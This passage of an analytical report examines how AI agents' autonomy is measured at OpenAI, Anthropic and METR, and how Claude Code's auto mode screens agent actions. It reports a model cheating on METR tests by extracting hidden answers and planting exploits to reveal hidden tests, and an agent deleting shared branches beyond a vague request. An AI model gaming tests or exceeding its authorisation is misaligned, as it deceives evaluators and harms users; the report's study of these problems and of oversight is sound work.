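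With a catalogue like Bloom's, a company can skip that conversation and submit hundreds of problems at once. People still chose the problems, but years ago and for other people. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics complained that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson (2026) criticises the complaint in *The Mathocalypse*, comparing it to the number theorist G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who wanted his strange new identities. Models can also propose questions. The mathematicians who extended Aletheia's Erdős solution asked Deep Think for an interesting generalisation. It suggested one, and they then proved a stronger version themselves.

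People do some of the simplifying and explaining, but AI systems do some of it too. When a pair of AI systems solved another Erdős problem directly in Lean in early 2026, a person translated the proof into an argument mathematicians could read. But Ho left GPT-5.4 Pro's paper unchanged, and Feng and two co-authors preferred an AI proof to their own and replaced theirs with it.

Even if AI models write better proofs, people still need to read them if they want to understand the results. Aaronson has no doubt that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 groups of papers, they would find many further uses for them. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre, unless people are happy to leave both the understanding and the applications to AI models.

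## How often researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic step in

OpenAI and Anthropic use their models to help build the next ones, and since September 2026 both have published estimates of how much people still contribute to that work. Both companies have logs of thousands of tasks, so they can look for patterns that can't be seen in the record of a single proof. If AI does most of this work, people may fail to understand how dangerous the resulting models are, which is one worry Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. OpenAI counts how often researchers step in while an agent works, whereas Anthropic rates how far the AI is in charge of each kind of task.

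### OpenAI's count of interventions

For OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, an AI agent classified the tasks that researchers had given to coding agents. "Researchers" here means everyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The method has three parts:

1. The classifier estimates how long a person would have needed for the task, as a rough measure of difficulty.
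2. It looks for evidence of whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves the task out if the outcome is uncertain.
3. It determines whether anybody intervened along the way.

Between January and July 2026, agents' success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But humans had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI concluded that agents "still require significant human steering", especially on more complex tasks.

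Agents therefore had help in more than half of their successes on these tasks. If they succeeded on 60% of the tasks, for example, they did so without help on fewer than 30%. They might also have succeeded alone on some of the tasks where they had help.

"At least one intervention" can also mean very little help or a great deal. Suppose people step in at random, on average once per 8.7 hours of work (measured by how long a person would need to do it). They would then intervene at least once in half of all six-hour tasks, since 1 − e^(−6/8.7) ≈ 0.5, but in only 29% of three-hour tasks. So longer tasks would involve help more often even if the agents needed no more of it per hour. If researchers instead intervened ten times in half of the six-hour tasks and never in the rest, the share would still be 50%, but the agents would be getting far more help.

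Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the success rate considerably. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 40 clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 40 are uncertain. Leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. It is more likely to be below 67% than above it, because tasks with clear outcomes are probably easier than average. An agent can run tests to check whether its code works, but it may take weeks to find out whether a research idea was any good.

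Restarts can also make the agents look more independent. If a researcher abandons a session and starts again with better instructions, the classifier may treat the second session as a separate task and record an unaided success. Such a count would leave out the engineer's two failed attempts with the billing records.

### What the agents work on

OpenAI also tracked which kinds of work researchers delegate, using a list of tasks that Epoch AI published in June 2026. The list is modelled on O\*NET, a database that economists use to divide jobs into tasks. It has more than sixty research tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Epoch AI compiled the list from earlier literature and brainstorming, and calls it a first attempt. Epoch AI also rated, from 0 to 5, how far it thinks current AI automates each task.

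OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, into these categories. Every category grew between January and August. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January, and technical help and run monitoring have grown notably since then. High-level planning remained a very small share of what the agents wrote.

That doesn't show how much of the planning people do. Choosing between two research directions may take one sentence, while testing the chosen one takes thousands of lines of code, so an agent that made every strategic decision could still spend few tokens on planning. OpenAI's statement that people set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue is more direct evidence, though it includes no numbers.

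Agents seem to be replacing some of the help that researchers used to give one another, a change that counts of interventions would not capture. Researchers post less often in one of OpenAI's main internal technical support channels, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the questions. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

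#### Working hours and spending

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the human total. Working hours measure activity and not results, so the ratio doesn't show that agents now do three-quarters of the research. An agent that spends eight hours looking for a bug in the wrong file adds a full workday to the total. If a new model does the same work twice as fast, its hours fall by half.

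Spending is also a poor measure of output. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of agent computing a day at list prices. The figure in OpenAI's November report was $2,400, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the highest use at $23,000 a day. The rise in median spending does not show that the median researcher's output quadrupled in a few months. Researchers also ran a record number of experiments each in August, but they had more computing power than before.

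OpenAI expects the pace of research to rise more slowly than these figures. As agents take over some tasks, researchers spend more of their time on those that are hardest to automate, and these tasks increasingly limit progress.

### Tasks completed without help

A second OpenAI report, published in November and also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that in October agents needed no help to complete 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

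The other 54% of tasks weren't necessarily failures, since agents may have finished some of them after a person stepped in. The figure also depends on how readily people intervene. Researchers who step in at the first sign of trouble, like California's cautious test drivers, will record fewer unaided successes than more patient colleagues with the same agent.

People also chose which tasks to delegate. In an earlier study of its own staff, Anthropic found that engineers tended to delegate tasks that were boring, low-stakes or easy to check, and kept most of the work that involved design or taste. If OpenAI's researchers do the same, agents would complete less than 46% of all research tasks of this length.

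The wide range of success rates means that a change in what people delegate could raise the average even if the agents stayed the same. Suppose researchers delegated only two kinds of task, monitoring and serving code, with fixed success rates of 79% and 25%. If none of the tasks were monitoring, the overall rate would be 25%. If 39% were, it would be 46%:

0.39 × 79% + 0.61 × 25% ≈ 46%.

Something like this may have happened, because the agents' output on monitoring had already grown notably by August. Comparing only tasks of two to four hours doesn't prevent it, since monitoring and coding tasks can take the same time. But researchers report giving agents more complex work, which would lower the average. A shift from no monitoring to 39% in seven months would also be extreme, so better agents probably account for at least part of the increase.

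OpenAI could separate the two causes by applying October's success rates to March's mix of tasks. In the example with two kinds of task, suppose monitoring made up 10% of the tasks in March and 39% in October. With October's agents and March's mix, the overall success rate would be about 30%. Of the 23-point increase, about 7 points would then come from better agents and 16 from the change in what people delegated. The real split could be quite different, but OpenAI would need only the number of tasks of each kind and their success rates to calculate it.

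If the 46% figure is roughly right, OpenAI's agents had a time horizon of perhaps two to three hours on the company's own work, counting only unaided successes. With researchers stepping in, it would be longer. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is compatible with the two-to-three-hour estimate because the intern works under human direction.

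### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also from September 2026, includes an index of how far AI has taken over the company's research and development. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes how Anthropic built it in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026):

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026.
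2. It organised them into a hierarchy of 542 kinds of task, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out these tasks.
4. A separate Claude model, acting as a judge, rated the degree of automation on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy).

Between these two ends, AI assists, collaborates or leads. At AL4, the level below full autonomy, AI can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise, which is presumably what Anthropic means by "leads". Wheatley instead describes the step from collaborating to leading as AI making more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. An agent could meet the first description but not the second, for example if it wrote a month's worth of code from a short request but had no say in the research direction.

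As of August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%, so in nearly two-thirds of the work it collaborated with people but did not lead. The judge rated none of the work fully autonomous.

The jump from under 1% to 26% could have happened without a comparable increase in Claude's independence, because many tasks may have been just below the threshold for "leads" in February. If tasks had been spread evenly between "collaborates" and "leads", an improvement of about a quarter of a level would have moved 26% of them over the threshold. The increase is still informative, because people now mainly supervise the tasks that crossed the threshold instead of sharing the work.

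The percentage also depends on how much each kind of task counts. If all 378 detailed kinds counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them, and splitting one large category into several smaller ones would change the result. If Anthropic instead weighted tasks by the hours people spent on them, the percentage would miss some of the automation, because a task would count for less once it took people less time.

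#### Who checks the rating

Claude models both investigated the tasks and rated them. The judge was separate from the investigator, so no model rated its own conclusions, but the two may share a tendency to give AI too much credit, or too little. The documents may also be incomplete, because agents' actions usually leave a log, while a researcher can talk a colleague out of a bad idea without leaving any record. Someone may also fix a clumsy result and then tell a Slack channel that Claude did it.

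Surveys of staff can also be unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and concluded that the report's survey of employees provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticized the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and its previous research had shown that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such surveys. Sampling 15,000 tasks improves on the sample size and relies less on memory. To test the judge, Anthropic could ask the people who did a few hundred of the tasks to rate them, and have outsiders rate the same tasks from the records.

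Outsiders with access to the company may still be unable to share what they learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research, rather than how much of it AI leads. METR published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain which was right. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations monitor the index from inside the company.

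Both companies have reasons to publish impressive numbers, since they sell agents and have been arguing that AI is advancing dangerously fast. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Anthropic released its index days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown, and that OpenAI's September report appeared alongside a similar appeal from its chief scientist. OpenAI's admission that its agents need significant steering is somewhat more credible because it goes against the company's interest in selling them.

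### Ratings from a smaller team

The ZGCM Team, from two Chinese institutes, used agents throughout the development of a small open language model. In the team's paper, *ZGCM-1* (2026), nine core contributors rated AI as more autonomous in experimentation, monitoring and deployment, and found that designing the architecture and learning algorithms depended more on human judgement.

One of the team's experiments illustrates the difference. The researchers compared ways to combine local layers, which consider only nearby text, with global layers, which consider all of it but take more compute. With three local layers for each global one, the test models had a prediction error of 1.92. With five, the error was 1.93 but training was slightly faster, and the team chose five. An agent can run such a comparison and report the numbers, but somebody still has to decide whether slightly faster training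 is worth an extra 0.01 of error.

Nine people rating their own project is a small sample, and METR's doubts about surveys apply to them too. But the order of the tasks is more reliable than the absolute ratings, because it would not change if everyone overestimated AI by the same amount. The order also partly agrees with OpenAI's figures, which come from logs instead of opinions and also show agents doing well at monitoring.

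The paper says that agents "autonomously" managed the computer cluster, prepared data and ran quick evaluations, and also that researchers directed them. Both can be true, because much of the steering could happen before a run, through the harness the agents shared. It contained context written by people, along with scripts and debugging experience that had already proved useful.

### Three measures of one project

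An intervention count, a decision share and a rated level can lead to different conclusions about an agent's autonomy. A decision share is the proportion of meaningful decisions that the agent makes, and Anthropic has estimated this share for its customers. For example, suppose two researchers each use the same agent to test whether removing duplicate web pages from the training data makes a model better at mathematics. The project has six tasks, from writing the filter to drafting a summary, and involves 40 meaningful decisions.

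The first researcher writes a detailed plan. Besides choosing the question and deciding when to stop, she makes 14 decisions in advance, including that every model must train on the same amount of text. The agent then works without interruption.

The second researcher also chooses the question and decides when to stop, but she sends only a short request. She approves extra computing time three times. She notices that the agent is comparing models trained on different amounts of text, which would make the result worthless, and tells it to restart the comparison. Both researchers reach the same correct answer.

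| Measure | Detailed plan | Short request |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 0 | 4 |
| Tasks completed unaided | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Decisions made by the agent | 24 of 40 (60%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Likely rating | AI collaborates | AI leads |
| Agent working hours | 25 | 40 |

The first researcher's agent is more autonomous by number of interventions, but the second researcher's is by the other two measures. The second agent also ranks higher on working hours, but only because it had to repeat the comparison it got wrong.

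Another judge could reasonably rate these projects differently. They might say that AI led the first project because nobody intervened after the plan was written, or that a plan settling 14 decisions is too detailed to count as a high-level prompt. In the second project, the researcher prevented a useless result, but "leads" still fits because noticing errors is part of supervising. A project can therefore receive a high rating even when its whole result depends on a person's corrections.

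The measures count each of the four interventions once and each decision once, so none of them distinguishes that correction from the approvals of computing time. To learn how much the correction mattered, the company could let the agent continue from the same point without it and see whether the agent detected the problem itself. This would be fairly cheap for a small experiment and very expensive for a large training run.

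The disagreement between the measures can also help explain trends. If researchers were only writing more detailed plans, the share of unaided tasks would rise, as it did at OpenAI, but ratings of how far AI leads should stay the same or fall. At Anthropic, those ratings rose sharply. Better agents, unlike more detailed plans, would explain both increases. This evidence is only suggestive, because the companies may differ and they measured different months. It would be more convincing if one company published both measures for the same tasks.

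## Tests of autonomy run without people

OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures come from ordinary work, where colleagues can step in at any time. In a test, an evaluator can forbid anyone to help the agent until it has finished its task or run out of time. METR's time horizon, probably the best-known measure of what agents can do, is based on such unaided runs. These runs rule out the possibility that somebody quietly corrected the agent, but they don't show what the same agent could achieve with a skilled user.

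### From timed professionals to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents.
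2. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long.
3. An agent attempts each task six times, within a limit on time and tokens, and a program scores the results.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's successes and failures. The curve gives the predicted chance of success for a task of any length, and the 50% horizon is the length at which it crosses 50%.

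If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the 50% horizon, the curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *p* is the chance of success and β measures how steeply it falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is exactly one half.

OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, is long out of date but makes a convenient example. It had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to a comment on the forum LessWrong by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. A curve through both points has a β of about 0.81 and gives these predictions:

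| Length of task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

An agent might be worth trying on a two-hour task if somebody checks the result, but too unreliable for a half-hour task if nobody does. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

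An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This limits what a harness can gain by retrying. If the agent succeeded half the time on the mixed third, ten attempts at every task would solve about 67% of them at least once, compared with 99.9% if every task had the same 50% chance.

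The horizon also isn't the time an agent spends working, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### The latest estimates

METR published its newest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In late 2025, METR had put that length at nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, about an eighth of a 40-hour week.

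The rate of growth is better established than the horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong author, reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between professionals would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be as low as 17 hours or as high as 92.

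Some of the uncertainty comes from leaving out people who failed. If one professional solves a task in four hours and two others give up, METR's average includes only the four hours, although most people would have needed longer. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. METR thinks its human times are probably too long, however, because the professionals know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day. The first error would shorten the horizons and the second would lengthen them, and nobody has measured them well enough to say which is larger.

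Most of the measurement problems come from long tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that METR more often had to guess how long people would take to do them. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. By May, METR was warning that its suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November suite includes much longer tasks, but most of their human times are also estimates, so the figure of a working week is rough.

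A tenfold increase in task length may also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. METR fits its curve on the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Difficulty hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The finding matters more for the history of the trend than for current models, which passed 30 minutes long ago.

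*How to game the METR plot* argues that the logistic assumption almost guarantees a steady exponential trend, because a model that solves slightly more tasks than the last one will land near the trend line. This is a fair objection to treating the trend's smoothness as a discovery, but it doesn't explain why newer models keep solving longer tasks.

### Human work before and after the run

Since nobody corrects the agent during these runs, human correction can't explain its successes. People still do a lot of work to set up and run the tests. Before a run begins, METR's staff choose tasks that a program can score and write instructions that somebody new to the project could follow. They also set limits on time and tokens, choose the harness, try it on a small set of practice tasks, and fix faults that make the agent fail for irrelevant reasons. In theory, a test of about 1,000 runs should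 take a day, but with repairs, restarts and checks it usually takes at least one to two weeks.

Little of this help gives the agent the solution to any particular task. METR tunes the harness on practice tasks, scores the agent on different ones, and counts all six attempts rather than only the best. Scores can still be somewhat too high, because the agent gets another attempt if a tester mistakes a genuine failure for a software fault.

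The complete instructions probably matter more. In *SWE-INTERACT*, the two best models solved about twice as many tasks when given a full specification. METR's professionals get the same full instructions as the agents, so the comparison is fair. But a company that gives an agent a vague request shouldn't expect the agent to match its published horizon. METR says as much, comparing its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, rather than what someone who knows the project could do.

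#### Agents that find the answer

Pfungst had to make sure that nobody near Clever Hans knew the answer, but in a software test the answer may be on the computer. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than with any other public model run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

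The model's measured horizon depended heavily on what METR counted as cheating and how it scored those runs. Programs and people look for suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. METR also believes that the prompts in the harness can influence how often a model cheats, so the people who write them may affect the result. Even when an agent succeeds without help from a person, somebody still has to check that it solved the intended task.

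### Whether work that passes the tests is acceptable

In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it. According to *ai time horizons double every seven months metr study shows* (2026), software project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark, for reasons including poor code quality and breaches of the project's conventions.

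If maintainers rejected half of the changes that passed a test, a score of 80% would mean that only 40% of the work was acceptable. But this probably understates the agents' ability, because maintainers also reject code written by people, often on first submission. A programmer would normally read the objections and try again. Many of the agents' changes might have needed only one more round, with steering from the maintainer, which an unaided test doesn't allow.

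METR's November update includes tasks that no program can score. In one, agents had to design tests of AI that METR's researchers could use, and the researchers found none of the designs good enough. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 still came out as "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes another task, in which models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Because there are only a few such tasks, it is hard to predict how fast models will improve on them.

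Other recent evidence points to a gap between tests and ordinary work. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee. In October, agents working on OpenAI's own research completed fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, and those tasks were far shorter than a working week. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the gap at more than thirtyfold for 80% reliability, though this compares company data with extrapolations from METR's chart rather than the measurements in it.

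These results suggest that a working week of well-specified software work is easier for an agent than one in an office, where the task is vaguer and some of the necessary information is known only to colleagues. They don't suggest that people secretly do the work in METR's tests.

### Freelance projects

Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) is closer to paid work. Agents get real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and the score is the share in which evaluators judge the agent's result at least as good as the professional's. Work that passes a program's tests but that no client would accept doesn't earn a point.

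The best agent scored 2.5% at the time. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The client's brief stays the same from one model to the next, as in the replay of image prompts, so better prompting by users can't explain the rise. Improvements have to come from the model, its harness or the amount of computing it uses. People build the harness, but they don't supply the design, animation or report the client ordered.

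The claim that AI autonomy is mostly hidden help is therefore much harder to defend now than it was in October 2025. An agent that matches a professional on two projects in five, with nobody correcting it, has considerable ability of its own. A more modest claim still holds, that agents depend on somebody to specify the work. A client writes a freelance brief for a stranger, and so has already done much of the framing that an employee would have to do herself. This may be one reason Fable 5.2 matched freelancers so often but fell short of Epoch AI's employees.

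The score also does not measure how badly the agent failed on the other 59% of projects. Some results may have been worthless, and others might have needed only one comment from the client, such as that the logo was the wrong colour.

### When the result depends on the user

A test without human help counts a nearly finished project as a failure, even if a competent user would have fixed it in five minutes. In the invented 20-step example, corrections raised the success rate from 36% to 82%, so the 36% figure would badly understate what people could do with that agent.

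A test run without people can misjudge how useful a model is, and how badly depends on the user. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. A model can describe a laboratory technique correctly and still be of limited use to novices, who may not know what to ask or may not notice when their work on the bench doesn't match the instructions.

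The result applies to novices using those models. A high score from testing the models alone on written questions could have led people to overestimate what novices would achieve with them. The trial didn't test trained biologists, so it doesn't show that the models were no help to them. In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, novices reached verified success about half as often as more knowledgeable users. That comparison wasn't randomised, but it is a reason to expect that the choice of participants matters.

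The trial could also have missed a small benefit, because two groups of about 76 people are usually too small to detect a true difference of five percentage points.

#### A trial with four arms

A trial could measure the agent's ability and the user's contribution together by assigning the same kind of task to four groups, or arms. Suppose the results were:

| Who does the task | Success rate |
|---|---|
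| Agent alone | 40% |
| Novice with agent | 45% |
| Expert with agent | 80% |
| Expert alone | 50% |

How much users matter to the agent's success depends on which people are tested. Someone who compared only the first two arms would conclude that users hardly matter, while someone who compared the first and third would conclude that they double the agent's success rate.

The expert's and the agent's contributions don't add up to the 80% they achieve together, because each party's contribution depends on whether the other is there. The expert adds 40 points to what the agent achieves alone (80 − 40), and the agent adds 30 points to what the expert achieves alone (80 − 50), which makes only 70. Adding what each achieves alone, 40% and 50%, gives 90%.

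As with the image prompts, the Shapley value settles this by averaging over both orders. The success rate with neither party counts as zero:

| Order | Expert's contribution | Agent's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Expert first, then agent | 50 | 30 |
| Agent first, then expert | 40 | 40 |
| Average | 45 | 35 |

The shares now add up to 80. By this measure, the expert deserves slightly more than half of the credit and the agent the rest.

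A manager deciding what to pay for should use the marginal figures instead. A company that already employs the expert would gain 30 points by buying the agent, and a company that already has the agent would gain 40 by hiring the expert. The Shapley shares are more useful for questions such as who did the work, where there is no reason to count either party first. Even then, they are a convention and don't show that the expert personally caused 45 of every 100 successes.

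In the trial, the expert and the agent together succeeded on 80% of tasks. If they had worked separately and their successes were independent, at least one of them would have succeeded on 70% (1 − 0.6 × 0.5). Either their strengths complement each other unusually well, or they solve some tasks together that neither could solve alone.

This design provides no way to divide the credit between the novice and the agent, because nobody tested the novice alone. If novices succeeded 5% of the time without the agent, their Shapley share would be 5 percentage points and the agent's would be 40. The same agent would then get most of the credit when a novice used it and less than half when an expert did.

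### Autonomy as a setting

Two products with the same success rate can need very different amounts of attention from their users. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user. (K. J. Kevin Feng isn't the mathematician who worked on Aletheia.) They describe five levels, named after the user's role:

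| Level | User's role | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only in particular situations |
| 5 | Observer | The agent acts alone, and the user can only watch |

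The levels describe granted autonomy, which is how far people let a system act without them. Feng, McDonald and Zhang illustrate this with an agent asked to write a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The agent has the same model, tools and request at every level. At level 1, the user chooses what to read while the agent suggests search terms. At level 3, the agent writes the plan and checks its references with the user, who can request changes but may have no way to take over.

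A capable agent can therefore have a low level of autonomy, while a simple program that only runs calculations in the background, unsupervised, has a high one. Buyers would need to know both the level and the time horizon, because the level doesn't show how well an agent would do without its user, and the time horizon doesn't show whether a product lets the user leave it unattended.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose autonomy certificates, which an independent body would issue to tell other developers and agents how an agent behaves. They think certificates could help people assess risk and build multi-agent systems. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has since adopted the levels to sort companies' internal agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels.

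Certificates would need more precise definitions than a short list of levels provides. ARC describes a level 4 agent as one that asks for approval in specified risky situations. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which also lists the levels, describes it as one that turns to the user when it meets an obstacle it can't overcome. An agent built to the second description might delete a database without asking, because it had met no such obstacle.

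The Defense Science Board's objection to levels applies here too, since one project can involve several. A user of Claude Code can approve every action in the morning and switch on automatic approval in the afternoon. A certificate for such a product could state the highest level its settings allow. That would be useful for assessing risk but wouldn't describe how most people use the product.

### Testing agents with their users

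Feng, McDonald and Zhang also want evaluators to let a user work with the agent during a test, so that autonomy and capability can be measured separately. Wang, Yang and colleagues make a broader case for such tests in their 2026 position paper, *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*. They argue that coding agents are now good enough that the main obstacle is how people communicate with them, supervise them and decide whether to trust them. Benchmarks that record only whether the final code passes can't measure progress in any of these areas.

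They propose four measures:

- Task alignment compares what the user meant with what the agent took the task to be.
- Steerability compares the agent's behaviour after an intervention with the change the user wanted.
- Verifiability is how often the user's judgement of the result agrees with the truth.
- Adaptability is how much the agent improves over successive sessions.

Joint activity testing in the nurse study found that participants couldn't reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. Verifiability comes closest to what was missing there. Wang and colleagues note that agents' code changes tend to be longer than necessary, which makes them harder to check. Tests an agent writes for its own code don't help much, because the user must check them too.

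If verifiability were measured as a simple rate of agreement with the truth, however, users who don't check anything would score well. If an agent is right 95% of the time, a user who approves every result is also right 95% of the time. Evaluators would need to report separately how many of the wrong results users catch. The other measures take a different kind of work. To score steerability, for example, somebody has to decide what the agent should have done after each intervention.

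Cost is one of the main objections to any test with people. A four-arm trial with four-hour tasks and 200 attempts in each of the three arms that involve people would take 2,400 hours of human work, more than a year for one full-time employee. Even then, 200 attempts per arm would be too few to distinguish the novice's 45% from the agent's 40%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 1,500 attempts per arm. About two dozen per arm would be enough to distinguish the expert with the agent from the agent alone.

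Such a trial is also hard to repeat. People remember the answer to a task they have done, so each new model needs new tasks or new participants, who may be more skilled than the earlier ones. Trials also lag behind the models. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and published in February 2026. Horizons would more than triple in that time if they double every 3.6 months.

Wang and colleagues suggest building models of human users, and *SWE-Together* has already tested coding agents with simulated ones. Simulated users are cheap, and an evaluator can give every agent the same one. But they may not get bored, misread an answer or approve something without looking, so tests that use them could make human supervision look better than it is. A small trial with real users could check whether agents rank in the same order as they do with simulated users.

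METR could run such a trial more cheaply than most, since it already has agents and professionals working separately on the same tasks. It would need to add professionals paired with agents, perhaps on a few dozen tasks, and count the professionals' failed attempts as well as timing the successful ones.

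## Oversight when approval becomes automatic

Real users, unlike simulated ones, get bored, and approving an action without reading it protects nobody. By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. On 14 August 2026, the company made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, though large business customers still had to switch it on. In auto mode, an AI model, rather than the user, screens the agent's actions.

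A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, an attentive user would also approve 97 of them. When Claude presented a plan, users rejected 39%, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. Plans may also go wrong more often than single commands, so it's impossible to tell from the two rates alone how many users had stopped reading the requests.

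### How auto mode works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design, from when auto mode was optional:

1. Some actions go ahead without a check. They include reading files and editing files inside the project, since the user can review and undo those edits later.
2. A separate AI model, the classifier, examines riskier actions, such as running commands or sending data to a website. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.
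3. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that errs towards blocking. If the answer is to block, it examines the action again and reasons about it before deciding.
4. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for permission.

The classifier has to assess both whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. In one case from the company's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent began deleting branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Auto mode is designed to block this because the request was vague and the deletion was hard to reverse.

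### The company's comparison with manual review

To compare auto mode with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually run. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals also give the overlap:

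| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have been little use even as a backup to auto mode. They refused six of the 116 commands it allowed, or about 5%, so using both checks would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also refused dangerous commands less often as a session went on, from about 17% of them early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Bainbridge's point that people can't watch an uneventful display for long seems to apply to permission requests too.

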